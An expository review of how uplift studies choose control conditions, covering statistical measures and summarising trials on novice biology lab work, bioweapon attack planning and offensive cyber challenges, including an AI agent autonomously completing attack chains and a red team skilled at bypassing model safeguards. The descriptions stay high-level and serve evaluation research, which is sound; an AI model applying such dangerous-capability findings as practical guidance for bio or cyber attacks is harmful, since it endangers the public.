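# Control conditions in studies of whether frontier AI models add capability

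## What does it mean to say that a model's outputs helped?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do a task when they can use an AI model than when they have something else to work with. Developers, government institutes and university researchers run these studies, many of them on biology and computer security. OpenAI has promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and Anthropic and Google have made similar promises, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues recount in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). "Counterfactual" here means compared with what the novice would have managed without the model, which depends on what the novice would have used instead.

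How much a model's outputs helped depends on what they are compared with, so there is no single true figure. Suppose three medical students each have half an hour to prepare for the same conversation with a father whose son is overweight. One has a search engine, one has a textbook, and one has a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of the day. An examiner gives them 7, 5 and 8 out of 10, respectively. The model added one point compared with the search engine and three compared with the textbook. Compared with a blank sheet of paper, it might have added six.

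*Communication-Based Teaching on Childhood Obesity and the Planetary Health Diet* (Festl-Wietek, Schröpel and colleagues, 2026) describes almost exactly this comparison, run at the University of Tübingen with 359 second-year medical students. In each of thirteen course sessions, students were randomly split into four groups, and each group had 30 minutes and could use only one source. The ChatGPT groups used GPT-3.5, which was not the strongest model available even in 2023. Two raters scored the written answers to five questions against a sample solution, with a maximum of 130 points per source across the thirteen sessions. They also counted correct information that went beyond the solution.

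| Source | Points out of 130 | ChatGPT's lead | Additional correct items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 107 | – | 262 |
| Educational videos | 100 | 7 | 92 |
| Google Search | 97 | 10 | 262 |
| Scientific papers | 60 | 47 | 122 |

ChatGPT's lead ranges from 7 to 47 points depending on which source it is compared with, and it scored no higher than Google on additional information. The smaller leads may be due to chance, since each source had only thirteen group answers and the researchers ran no significance tests. The largest lead partly reflects the teachers' choice of papers, which did not contain the sample solution to one of the five questions, so the raters had to accept substitute answers.

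### The outcome nobody sees

Uplift is the change in performance on a task that access to a model, or to its outputs, causes, measured against a stated alternative. For a person $i$, write $Y_i(M)$ for the score with the model and $Y_i(C)$ for the score the same person would have reached, on the same task at the same time, with the alternative. Then

$$\text{uplift}_i = Y_i(M) - Y_i(C).$$

The result can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the usual name "human uplift study" a misnomer for this reason, because some of these studies find no improvement. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial.)

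The definition also shows why the Tübingen leads differ so much. Let $S$ stand for the search engine and $T$ for the papers. The uplift over the papers minus the uplift over the search engine is

$$[Y(M) - Y(T)] - [Y(M) - Y(S)] = Y(S) - Y(T).$$

The chatbot's lead was 10 points over Google and 47 points over the papers. The 37-point difference between those leads is the gap between Google and the papers, so it would have been the same with a better or worse chatbot.

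We cannot measure $\text{uplift}_i$ directly, because a student who has prepared with the model cannot go back and prepare without it, so one of the two scores is always missing. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) classes it as a logical limit and not merely a statistical one, because more data on the same person would not remove it. The underlying idea, that each person has one possible outcome for every treatment, goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on agricultural field trials, and Donald Rubin popularised it in the 1970s.

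Testing people only before and after they use a model can greatly overstate how much it helped, because they might have improved without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial in which students barred from using AI went from 30.6% of questions correct to 56.3% over a single learning session. Access to AI added a further 7.2 percentage points. Scores among students with AI access therefore rose by about 33 points, mostly from studying. Attributing the whole rise to the model would credit it with more than four times what it contributed.

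Random assignment solves the problem for groups, though not for individuals. When chance decides who gets the model, talent, motivation and prior knowledge differ between the groups only by luck, and luck matters less as the groups grow. The average score of the group without the model can therefore be used to estimate what the group with the model would have scored without it. This fails with three students, because the one with the model may just be the best student. It also fails if one person's result depends on what another person received, or if members of the comparison group use the AI tools they were meant to do without (contamination).

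A trial of this kind estimates an average effect, which can be positive even when fewer than half of the people benefit. An exercise in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) asks readers to construct such a case. Suppose that among 100 people the model turns 30 failures into successes, misleads 10 people who would have succeeded alone, and makes no difference to the other 60. The success rate rises by 20 points, but only 30 people are better off. No trial could separate the 30 gains from the 10 losses, because nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the model. This is a problem for studies of misuse because, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, the worry there is the gain to a determined bad actor, not to a typical user.

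### Difference and ratio

Many tasks have only two results, success or failure. If a share $p_M$ of the people with the model succeed and a share $p_C$ of the comparison group, there are two common ways to state the uplift:

$$D = p_M - p_C \qquad\qquad R = \frac{p_M}{p_C}$$

Suppose a trial has two arms (groups that receive different tools) of 50 people each. With the model, 15 people succeed, compared with 10 using a search engine. The success rates are 30% and 20%, so the difference $D$ is 10 percentage points and the ratio $R$ is 1.5. On a harder task, 3 people succeed with the model and 2 with the search engine. $R$ is still 1.5, but $D$ falls to 2 points, which is a difference of one person.

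The CONSORT guidelines, a widely used set of reporting rules for randomised medical trials, recommend giving both the ratio and the absolute difference. One of their extensions, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, explains that ratios tend to be more stable across populations with different starting risks, but a ratio alone can make the effect seem larger than it is when the outcome is rare. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* reports that past reviews found only 8% to 20% of trials followed the advice.

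Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio as the main measure of uplift, and they report that Anthropic has used it in its own studies. They argue that because a ratio has no units, readers can compare a gain in accuracy with a gain in speed. This is convenient, but they do not discuss the limit on the ratio when it compares success rates. Since the success rate with the model, $p_M$, cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed $1/p_C$, where $p_C$ is the comparison group's success rate. If half of that group succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed 2, however capable the model is. They offer a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should concern safety researchers, but a trial that counts successes can reach 5 only if at most 20% of the comparison group succeeds. Giving that group better tools can raise its success rate above 20% and make the threshold impossible to reach with any model.

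If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio's denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has made something possible that was impossible before. This is reasonable if the true rate of unaided success is zero, but in a small trial the true rate may be higher. If people have a 5% chance of succeeding unaided, a comparison group of 20 will have no successes about 36% of the time.

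### People and student models

A frontier model's outputs can help another model as well as a person. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on text from the frontier model (the teacher). The outputs helped if the student scores higher than it would have after training on something else, such as textbook material or text from an open-source model (one whose weights anyone can download and run).

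Calling this "uplift" stretches current usage. Leading organisations already use the term in contradictory ways, as Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. A paper from RAND, a policy research institute, uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute reserves it for what bad actors could do with a model's help. OpenAI, which seldom uses the term, has applied it to improvements from one version of a model to the next, with no human involved.

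The same logic still applies to a student model. Training it on other material would also have produced some outcome, and the measured benefit depends on which material is used for comparison. A before-and-after test can mislead here too, because some of the student model's improvement may come from training itself, just as some of a human student's improvement comes from spending an hour studying.

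Experiments on models have one large advantage over experiments on people: anyone with a model's weights can copy the model. A researcher can train one copy on the frontier model's text and an identical copy on a textbook, then compare the results. Apart from randomness in the training runs, any difference comes from the training data, so researchers don't need to assign anything at random. The main difficulty is matching the two sets of training data in everything except their source. Researchers may then report the gain as the "gap recovered", the share of the distance to the frontier model that training closes, though this measure has its own problems.

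### Control conditions and baselines

Whatever the comparison group has in place of the thing under test is the control condition. People often call it "the baseline", and Paskov and colleagues recommend against this. They keep "control condition" for the comparison group inside one study, whose job is to identify a causal effect, and use "baseline" for a reference point that helps readers compare the size of effects across studies or over time. (A third common meaning, the score before the experiment starts, they set aside.)

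A trial's control condition may not be the baseline needed for a decision. Suppose a trial this year finds that people with a new model beat people with a search engine by 10 points. The result is valid for that control condition. But a regulator who wants to know whether the new model is more dangerous than what was on the market two years ago needs a comparison with those older products, which the trial does not provide. Baselines also drift. If each year's evaluators use last year's tools as their reference point, they may find a modest gain of 5 points every time, and after four years the gains will total 20 points without any single report showing that total. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. An outdated baseline has the opposite problem, because it compares a new model with how people used to work.

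Those interviews are the best available account of how researchers choose controls in practice. In July and August 2025 the team approached 53 people with experience of running uplift studies on language models and interviewed the 16 who agreed, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Two team members independently coded every transcript for recurring themes. Of the 16 studies discussed, 15 were randomised trials with at least two arms, six were mainly about biology, and seven concerned misuse in some form. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Seven of the studies were unpublished, and three of those will probably remain so for proprietary or security reasons, so the interviews include material that a literature search would miss.

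The experts described wide variation in controls. Some studies restrict the comparison group to basic internet search or to tools without AI, while others give it human experts or different software. Paskov and colleagues attribute the variation to the way people adopt language models. People seldom replace a single earlier tool with a model, and instead add it to the many tools they already use. One interviewee gave the example of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Before Copilot, programmers already had autocomplete and editors with many other aids, some of which people used to call AI and no longer do. Two competent teams may disagree about which of these tools belong in the control condition.

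Control conditions vary in the same way in trials on a harmless subject, medical teaching. The Tübingen team compared ChatGPT with search, papers and videos. *Chatgpt vs traditional pedagogy*, a trial with 121 students new to urology, compared it with a 90-minute lecture and included another group that had both ChatGPT and a lecture within the same 90 minutes. Kalam, Masoud and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students*, compared ChatGPT with their medical school's own resources and public online material. All three teams wanted to know whether ChatGPT helps medical students, but their results measure different quantities because the comparisons differ.

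The interview sample was small, at 16 experts. Fourteen worked at American institutions, and only one worked at an AI company. The paper also describes the range of controls without counting how many studies used each. Although it is good evidence that practice varies, it is weak evidence about which practice is most common. The experts suggested a modest remedy, which was for researchers to state which earlier tool or way of working the model displaces and, for common settings, to agree on standard bundles of tools for comparison groups.

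### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Developers publish benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right by itself, with nearly every release. A high score does not show that the model would help people a great deal, because uplift is $Y(M) - Y(C)$ and a benchmark measures neither term. It has no comparison group from which to measure $Y(C)$, and people with a search engine may do as well as a model that answers 95% of the questions correctly. It also has no user, whereas $Y(M)$ is the score of a person working with the model, who may ask the wrong question, leave out a detail or disbelieve a correct answer.

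Researchers can measure how much the user matters. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a standard benchmark to compare the accuracy of models alone, people alone, and people after chatting with a model. Alone, GPT-4o scored on average 25 percentage points higher than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. When people used the models, the gap fell to 9 points, or to 5 when people had first tried each question themselves. In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Some GPT-4o users gave the model less information than the benchmark does, while Llama users could sometimes catch its mistakes.

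The result most relevant to uplift is how much better people did on each question with the model than alone. This improvement correlated at only about 0.26 with the model's own accuracy, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The participants were paid online workers using models now well behind the frontier, so the exact figures will be out of date.

Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful material out of a model, involves people using the model but usually doesn't compare them with people working without it. Vaccaro and colleagues object that such exercises end once the harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely establish what a motivated person could have done with ordinary web search. They propose a trial with three conditions: people with conventional tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Comparing people with and without the model gives the uplift. The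 model-alone condition helps to show whether the users contributed anything or only passed on what the model would have produced without them.

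## What have trials with an internet-only control group found?

The usual control condition in uplift trials became the internet-only control, a group that may search the web but may not use AI models. It was chosen mainly because someone who wants to learn an unfamiliar task without an AI model will probably search the web.

In a trial with an internet-only control group, the AI group normally has the web as well, so the trial compares the web with the web plus a model. The Tübingen team instead gave each group a single source, so they compared a chatbot with a search engine. People who have both the web and a model sometimes do worse than the control group, even though they can ignore the model, because it can waste their time or give them a wrong answer that they believe.

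RAND and OpenAI both used this design in early 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports RAND's trial, in which small teams planned a hypothetical attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. No team could use print sources. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one model produced plans that scored slightly lower for viability and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's trial, which gave written tasks to 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was significant.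 The models in both trials are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

"Internet access" still leaves a lot to decide. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, set out their rules resource by resource for a trial in a working laboratory ("LLM" stands for large language model):

| Resource | Internet-only arm | Arm with models |
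|---|---|---|
| Search engines, websites, YouTube, online textbooks, scientific databases | Yes | Yes |
| Forums, question-and-answer sites, social media | Read only | Read only |
| Email, messaging apps, chatrooms | No | No |
| Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Other companies' models | No | No |

The team chose the permitted resources to match what a novice could easily access. They banned posting and messaging because a stranger could answer participants' questions in real time, and the trial would then partly measure the effect of that help. They also had to block the AI-written summaries in search results, so the control group searched without a feature that ordinary users now see by default.

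The ban on asking other people for help makes both arms less realistic, because a determined novice would post questions on forums and write to experts. Researchers could allow this in both arms, and the model would still be the only difference between them. But a patient expert on a forum can do some of what a model does, so the control group would probably improve more than the AI arm and the measured uplift would shrink.

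### Written questions

Trials using written questions have found the largest uplifts over web search. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of difficult problems. ("In silico" means done on a computer, and "dual-use" means useful for both good and harm.) Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those in the AI arm could consult several 2025 frontier models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and check one model's answers against another's.

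The team assigned people to conditions in two ways. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which made up six of the eight problem sets. Over two months, they alternated between tasks with the models and tasks without them. Comparing each person's results under both conditions removes the effect of differences in talent, but what a participant learns from a model may help on a later task without one. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and could program, did the coding tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, usually for a single task. Nothing could carry over between conditions, but luck had more influence on which group got the better programmers.

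Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the web, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The adjusted accuracy rates were about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which is a ratio of about 3.4. The discrepancy arises because 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds, as the team's label for the interval indicates. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Starting from 5% accuracy and multiplying the odds by 4.16 gives

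$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4.16 \approx 0.219, \qquad \frac{0.219}{1 + 0.219} \approx 0.18,$$

or about 18% accuracy. In the notation of the previous section, $R$ is roughly 3.4 and $D$ roughly 12 percentage points. That is still a large uplift.

On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices using models beat experts who could search the web but not use AI. On one test of practical virology knowledge, for example, novices scored 5.1% with the web and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had what the researchers call ample time. Experts might have done much better with more time.

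The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of research skills, the scores were 61% and 42%. Many participants evidently failed to get correct answers that the models could have given, or got them and didn't trust them.

Humanity's Last Exam, a public collection of very hard questions, was the clearest exception. Novices with models scored 27.8%, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers suggest that back-and-forth between person and model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. Online access to the benchmark's questions may also explain the gap. A few participants found them posted in full, and the team stopped collecting data on the benchmark early for that reason.

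On a long virology design problem, the control group scored 0.582 and the AI arm 0.534, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For this task the researchers had given every participant the published paper that describes the relevant method, and they suspect that this reduced the uplift. Suppose 20% of people would find the right paper with a search engine and 80% would find it with a model, and 60% of those who have the paper solve the problem. If participants have to find the paper themselves, 12% of the control group and 48% of the AI arm succeed, so $R$ is 4. If the researchers give everyone the paper, 60% of each group succeeds and $R$ is 1, because the trial no longer measures how much the model helps people find literature.

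The models were probably not useless to these participants, since the same cohort averaged 0.778 with models and 0.167 without on another programming task. The supplied paper may explain the result on the virology problem, but two other factors may have contributed. The researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions for human participants, and the models sometimes refused to help with the problem.

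### Laboratory work

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to the internet-only arm and 77 to the arm with models. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and participants could use their assigned tools only during these sessions. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which arm they were in. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off.

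Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using non-pathogenic substitutes for anything dangerous. They received goals but no instructions, worked without human guidance, and chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff scored the samples against measured thresholds without knowing which arm of the trial each sample came from.

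The team's preregistered main outcome was completion of all three core tasks: growing cells, molecular cloning (assembling specified pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. Only four people with models and five with just the web completed all three.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a micropipette (preliminary) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
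| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Some of these rates were calculated from the differences and ratios that the team reports. None of the differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest. If the models made no difference, a gap this large in their favour would still occur about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded at growing cells with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. Analysing only the people who stayed is riskier than analysing everyone, because different kinds of people may drop out of each arm. The AI arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts.

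Since most tasks had so few successes, the team also pooled all five in one statistical model. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. The statistical model assigns each participant a level of skill and each task its own difficulty and its own effect of AI access. It assumes that these effects are somewhat similar, so results from the other tasks help estimate the effect on a task with few successes. For a new task of the same general kind, the team estimates that access to AI models multiplies the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, the true ratio has a 95% probability of falling in that range, so access could plausibly cut the success rate by a quarter or more than double it. The team puts the chance of some benefit at about 86%.

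People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI arm than of the internet-only arm completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the fourth. A separate analysis that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that access to models helped people advance.

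In the exit survey, both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This doesn't necessarily show that participants found video more helpful than AI, because the AI arm could split its votes among several models. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

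By contrast, the task in an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States was too easy. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce the precursor of insulin, a routine exercise that takes about three days. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. One person in the control group and three in the AI arm finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four. A final chemical test confirmed the product for two people in the control group and three in the AI arm.

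A difference of one person in ten is too small to tell how large the uplift is, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. Experts also stepped in when participants in either group got stuck, which probably helped the control group do so well. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that a good task is one that almost nobody can complete without AI. If most of the control group succeeds anyway, a model can't improve the results much. Their advice is sensible, but the larger trial shows that a task can also be too hard. If nearly everyone fails even with a model, the trial can't show a difference between the groups.

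The pilot's observations of how people used the models are more informative than its scores. During preparations, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept giving volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The text-based o1 model mostly avoided this error, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### Attacks on computer systems

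Cyber tasks are a useful comparison because people do them entirely on a screen but still have to carry out a sequence of actions. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Half the participants could use frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. RAND's summary describes the other half only as lacking AI access. The comparison with the internet-only trials is only approximate because it is unclear how much of the web this group could use.

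Participants worked through three chains of challenges, each resembling a complete attack. AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people finished a chain, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder ones. On the easiest chain, access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the models gave people some basic skills or the motivation to continue, but did not help equally at every later stage.

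The models' safeguards may have lowered the AI group's results. Half of the people with AI access received at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three times or more. The safety classifiers were off in the laboratory trial, so the two null results apply to slightly different cases: novices using the models' full knowledge of biology, and attackers using chatbots that sometimes refuse.

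A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models act on a computer instead of only answering questions (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no real cyber knowledge and intervened only when a process hung. People working with the chatbots of August 2025 had mostly failed the harder challenges despite having eight hours.

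This test had models working almost alone rather than helping novices, so it does not measure uplift directly. It also changed two things at once, because the models were newer and could act on their own. The challenges had no defenders trying to detect the attack, which limits how far the result applies to real targets. Still, anyone able to install the program can apparently leave it to do these tasks, so it would be hard to argue that access to AI makes no difference to them. The result also suggests that the earlier null result was specific to 2025 chatbots and the people using them.

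### Why written and practical tasks give different results

The ratios of about 3.4 on written questions and about 1.4 in the laboratory suggest that models help people answer questions much more than they help them do practical work. Some of this contrast comes from using ratios. In cell culture, 55% of the control group succeeded, so no model could have raised the ratio above 1.8. The gain there was 13.6 percentage points, slightly more than the average gain of about 12 points on the written questions. But the use of ratios does not explain all of the contrast, because some written sets showed much larger gains, such as a rise from 10% to 41% on questions about human pathogens, and the full laboratory sequence showed no gain.

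Hong and colleagues suggest that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and demonstration, and that text may convey it poorly. Their own results support this only in part. Models helped most clearly with growing cells, even though that task requires careful handling and an eye for whether the cells look healthy. They did not help with molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right DNA fragments and materials, which people do on a screen. The models often suggested the wrong ones. Participants with models sent their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but were about as likely to request the correct materials.

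The number of steps that must succeed may matter more than whether the task is physical. A written question usually needs one correct answer, but a laboratory sequence or a cyberattack requires success at every stage, so a single stage where the model doesn't help can limit how many people finish. If a model raised the success rate by a quarter at each of three independent stages, the completion rate for the whole sequence would nearly double, because $1.25^3 \approx 1.95$. The laboratory trial showed no sign of such compounding, and cloning is the likely bottleneck. The cyber trial showed a similar pattern, with gains in the early stages of an attack and failure later.

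Video could explain some of the difference too, because it strengthens the control group. YouTube demonstrations prepare people well for handling cells but are nearly useless for answering obscure multiple-choice questions. If this is right, people who watched more videos should have had less to gain from a model. In the internet-only arm, participants who searched YouTube more did have more success at cell culture, while in the AI arm the two were hardly related. We would expect this pattern if models and videos partly replace each other. But the difference between the arms could easily be due to chance. Participants also chose how much to search, so those who searched more may simply have been more diligent.

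There is good evidence that people used the models poorly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a cell culture might have been the quickest way to get help with it. A researcher who helped to run the trial, from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, points out that such trials measure the model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. They may therefore understate what the model could contribute once people learn to use it or others build better tools around it. RAND's second study fits this account, since the challenges became easy once a model could act without a novice relaying its instructions.

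Poor use of the models cannot explain the whole contrast. The novices who answered written questions also did worse with the models than the models did alone, yet they still did much better than novices who had only web search. In the laboratory, people who used the models more did not succeed at cell culture significantly more often. That result is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask more questions, but it does not support the idea that more prompting would have been enough.

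The laboratory result is uncertain as well as small because only nine of the 153 participants finished the core sequence. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% in the internet-only arm and 40% in the AI arm, and a panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had little statistical power to detect even a doubling of the success rate. The pooled estimate reduces this problem but depends on the assumptions of the statistical model.

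The pooled laboratory ratio has an upper limit of 2.62, which is below the 3.4 that Zhang and colleagues found on written questions. Converting the lower limit of their odds ratio as before gives a ratio of about 2.4, so the two ranges overlap slightly. By this rough comparison, chance alone could explain the gap between the two biology trials only if the laboratory trial underestimated the models' benefit and the written trial overestimated it. More probably, mid-2025 models really did help novices less in the laboratory than on written questions, though nobody yet knows how much of the difference was due to weak advice on particular steps and how much to the novices.

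### Were novices the right people to test?

Critics of the laboratory trial object that it tested the wrong people. People with training know what to ask a model and can often tell when the answer is wrong, so they should benefit from a better model before beginners do. If developers wait for a trial to show that beginners can do dangerous work, they will learn of the risk late. The critics also note that people with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995.

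The main argument for testing novices is that there are many of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass deaths if given the means. A country of 300 million would then contain about 300 such people, but the expected number among 200,000 biologists with PhDs is 0.2. Making beginners slightly more capable could therefore matter more than making experts much more capable. This assumes the slight improvement is enough for some beginners to succeed, but a 5% completion rate on a simplified version of the work gives little reason to think it was enough in 2025.

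Evidence is mixed on whether experts or novices gain more from AI access. In OpenAI's 2024 trial the biologists gained more than the students, while in RAND's cyber trial the novices gained more than the technical participants on the easiest chain. Neither pattern is statistically secure. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports that biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with the model as with the internet alone. Because the task was written, the result provides little evidence of what experts would gain in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience of biology changed the effect of AI access, but nobody in their sample had much experience.

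Hong and colleagues, who ran the laboratory trial, accept much of the objection and warn against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. The METR researcher agrees that the trial directly addresses only one scenario, in which a beginner uses AI to do laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach. But the trial established how well novices do with the web alone, which had been a major point of disagreement, so a future trial that finds a larger uplift will be easier to interpret.

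The same researcher wants work on expert trials to begin now and expects them to be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success at original research is harder to score than success at an established procedure. Experts also differ from each other far more than beginners do. A postdoctoral researcher with three years at the bench and a professor with twenty are both experts, and random assignment would need large groups to balance them. Each expert could instead do two matched tasks in random order, one with the web and one with the web plus a model. But it is difficult to find two tasks that are equally hard and similar enough to compare, yet different enough that experts can't use what they learned from the model in the first task to complete the second.

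## When is a textbook or ordinary teaching the right comparison for people?

People who learn a subject by searching the web have to find the material, judge whether it is correct and guess what to read first. The author of a good textbook has already done this for them. Each chapter builds on the last, and editors and teachers have had years to catch mistakes. But a book can't answer a question in the reader's own words or suggest what went wrong in a failed attempt. A language model can do both, though nobody has checked its answers beforehand.

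A textbook control is a group that gets ordinary teaching material instead of the model. It tests whether the model helps people more than public knowledge that is already organised. Some of a model's uplift over web search may have been available from a library, and a textbook control excludes that part from the measured uplift.

A textbook is the right comparison if people would have had one without the model. School pupils do, but it is less clear whether people seeking to misuse a model would. In the blog post *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that a language model adds to the danger of bioweapons only if it provides information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and lists textbooks among the alternatives. Anthropic had claimed that its models could help a bad actor more than the internet alone. 1a3orn asks whether that help would still be significant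 if the bad actor also had biology textbooks or journal subscriptions.

A textbook is easily available to a novice only if the novice knows which one to get. In the Massachusetts laboratory trial, the internet-only arm could read online textbooks, but nobody told them which ones were worth reading. Researchers who give participants the right book have made a choice for them that a beginner might get wrong. A control group with the web and a well-chosen book is therefore better equipped than most novices, and a trial that uses it will probably understate what a model adds for them. A group with a book and no web may be worse equipped than most novices.

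### RAND's ban on print

Critics of RAND's 2024 attack-planning trial object that its ban on print sources left the comparison group without textbooks. Models are trained partly on them, so the critics think the teams with a model had a passable substitute for a textbook, which the internet-only teams lacked.

Mouton and colleagues also barred the dark web and non-English sources, and said all three rules were meant to ensure consistency between teams. Defenders of the study call this a reasonable trade-off and point out that most textbooks are now available online, although it is unclear whether teams could pay for them.

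The criticism of the design is sound, but it doesn't explain why RAND found no uplift. If denying books to the comparison group had any effect, it should have made the models look more useful than they were. Even so, the four internet-only teams averaged 3.52 on a nine-point scale of viability, and the eight main teams with a model averaged 3.30. There were too few teams to be confident about either the lack of uplift or the effect of the book ban, since the internet-only scores alone ranged from 2.99 to 4.32.

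The models were also poor substitutes for a textbook. One refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The other answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The ban would matter much more with a model that answered freely and accurately, so it would be harder to defend in a trial today.

An additional team, made up of people skilled at getting around models' safeguards, wrote the plan with the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attribute its strength on the biological side mainly to diligent reading of academic literature, not to the model. The score isn't strictly comparable with the others, because fewer experts judged this plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Still, published work helped this team more than a 2023 model did, and the team used no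 printed sources.

### Doing better and learning less

In the RAND trial, the teams with a model had it throughout. Education researchers usually want to know what people can do after they lose access to the model. People's performance with the model and their performance without it afterwards can change in opposite directions.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues) describes a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, and the pupils practised on exercises, then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Only the practice period differed between the groups. Some classes had their textbook and notes but no devices. Others also had laptops with GPT Base, a plain chat interface to GPT-4. A third set had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with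 instructions that told it to give hints instead of answers and included correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

| Resources during practice | Practice score | Exam score, no resources |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Textbook, notes and GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Textbook, notes and GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

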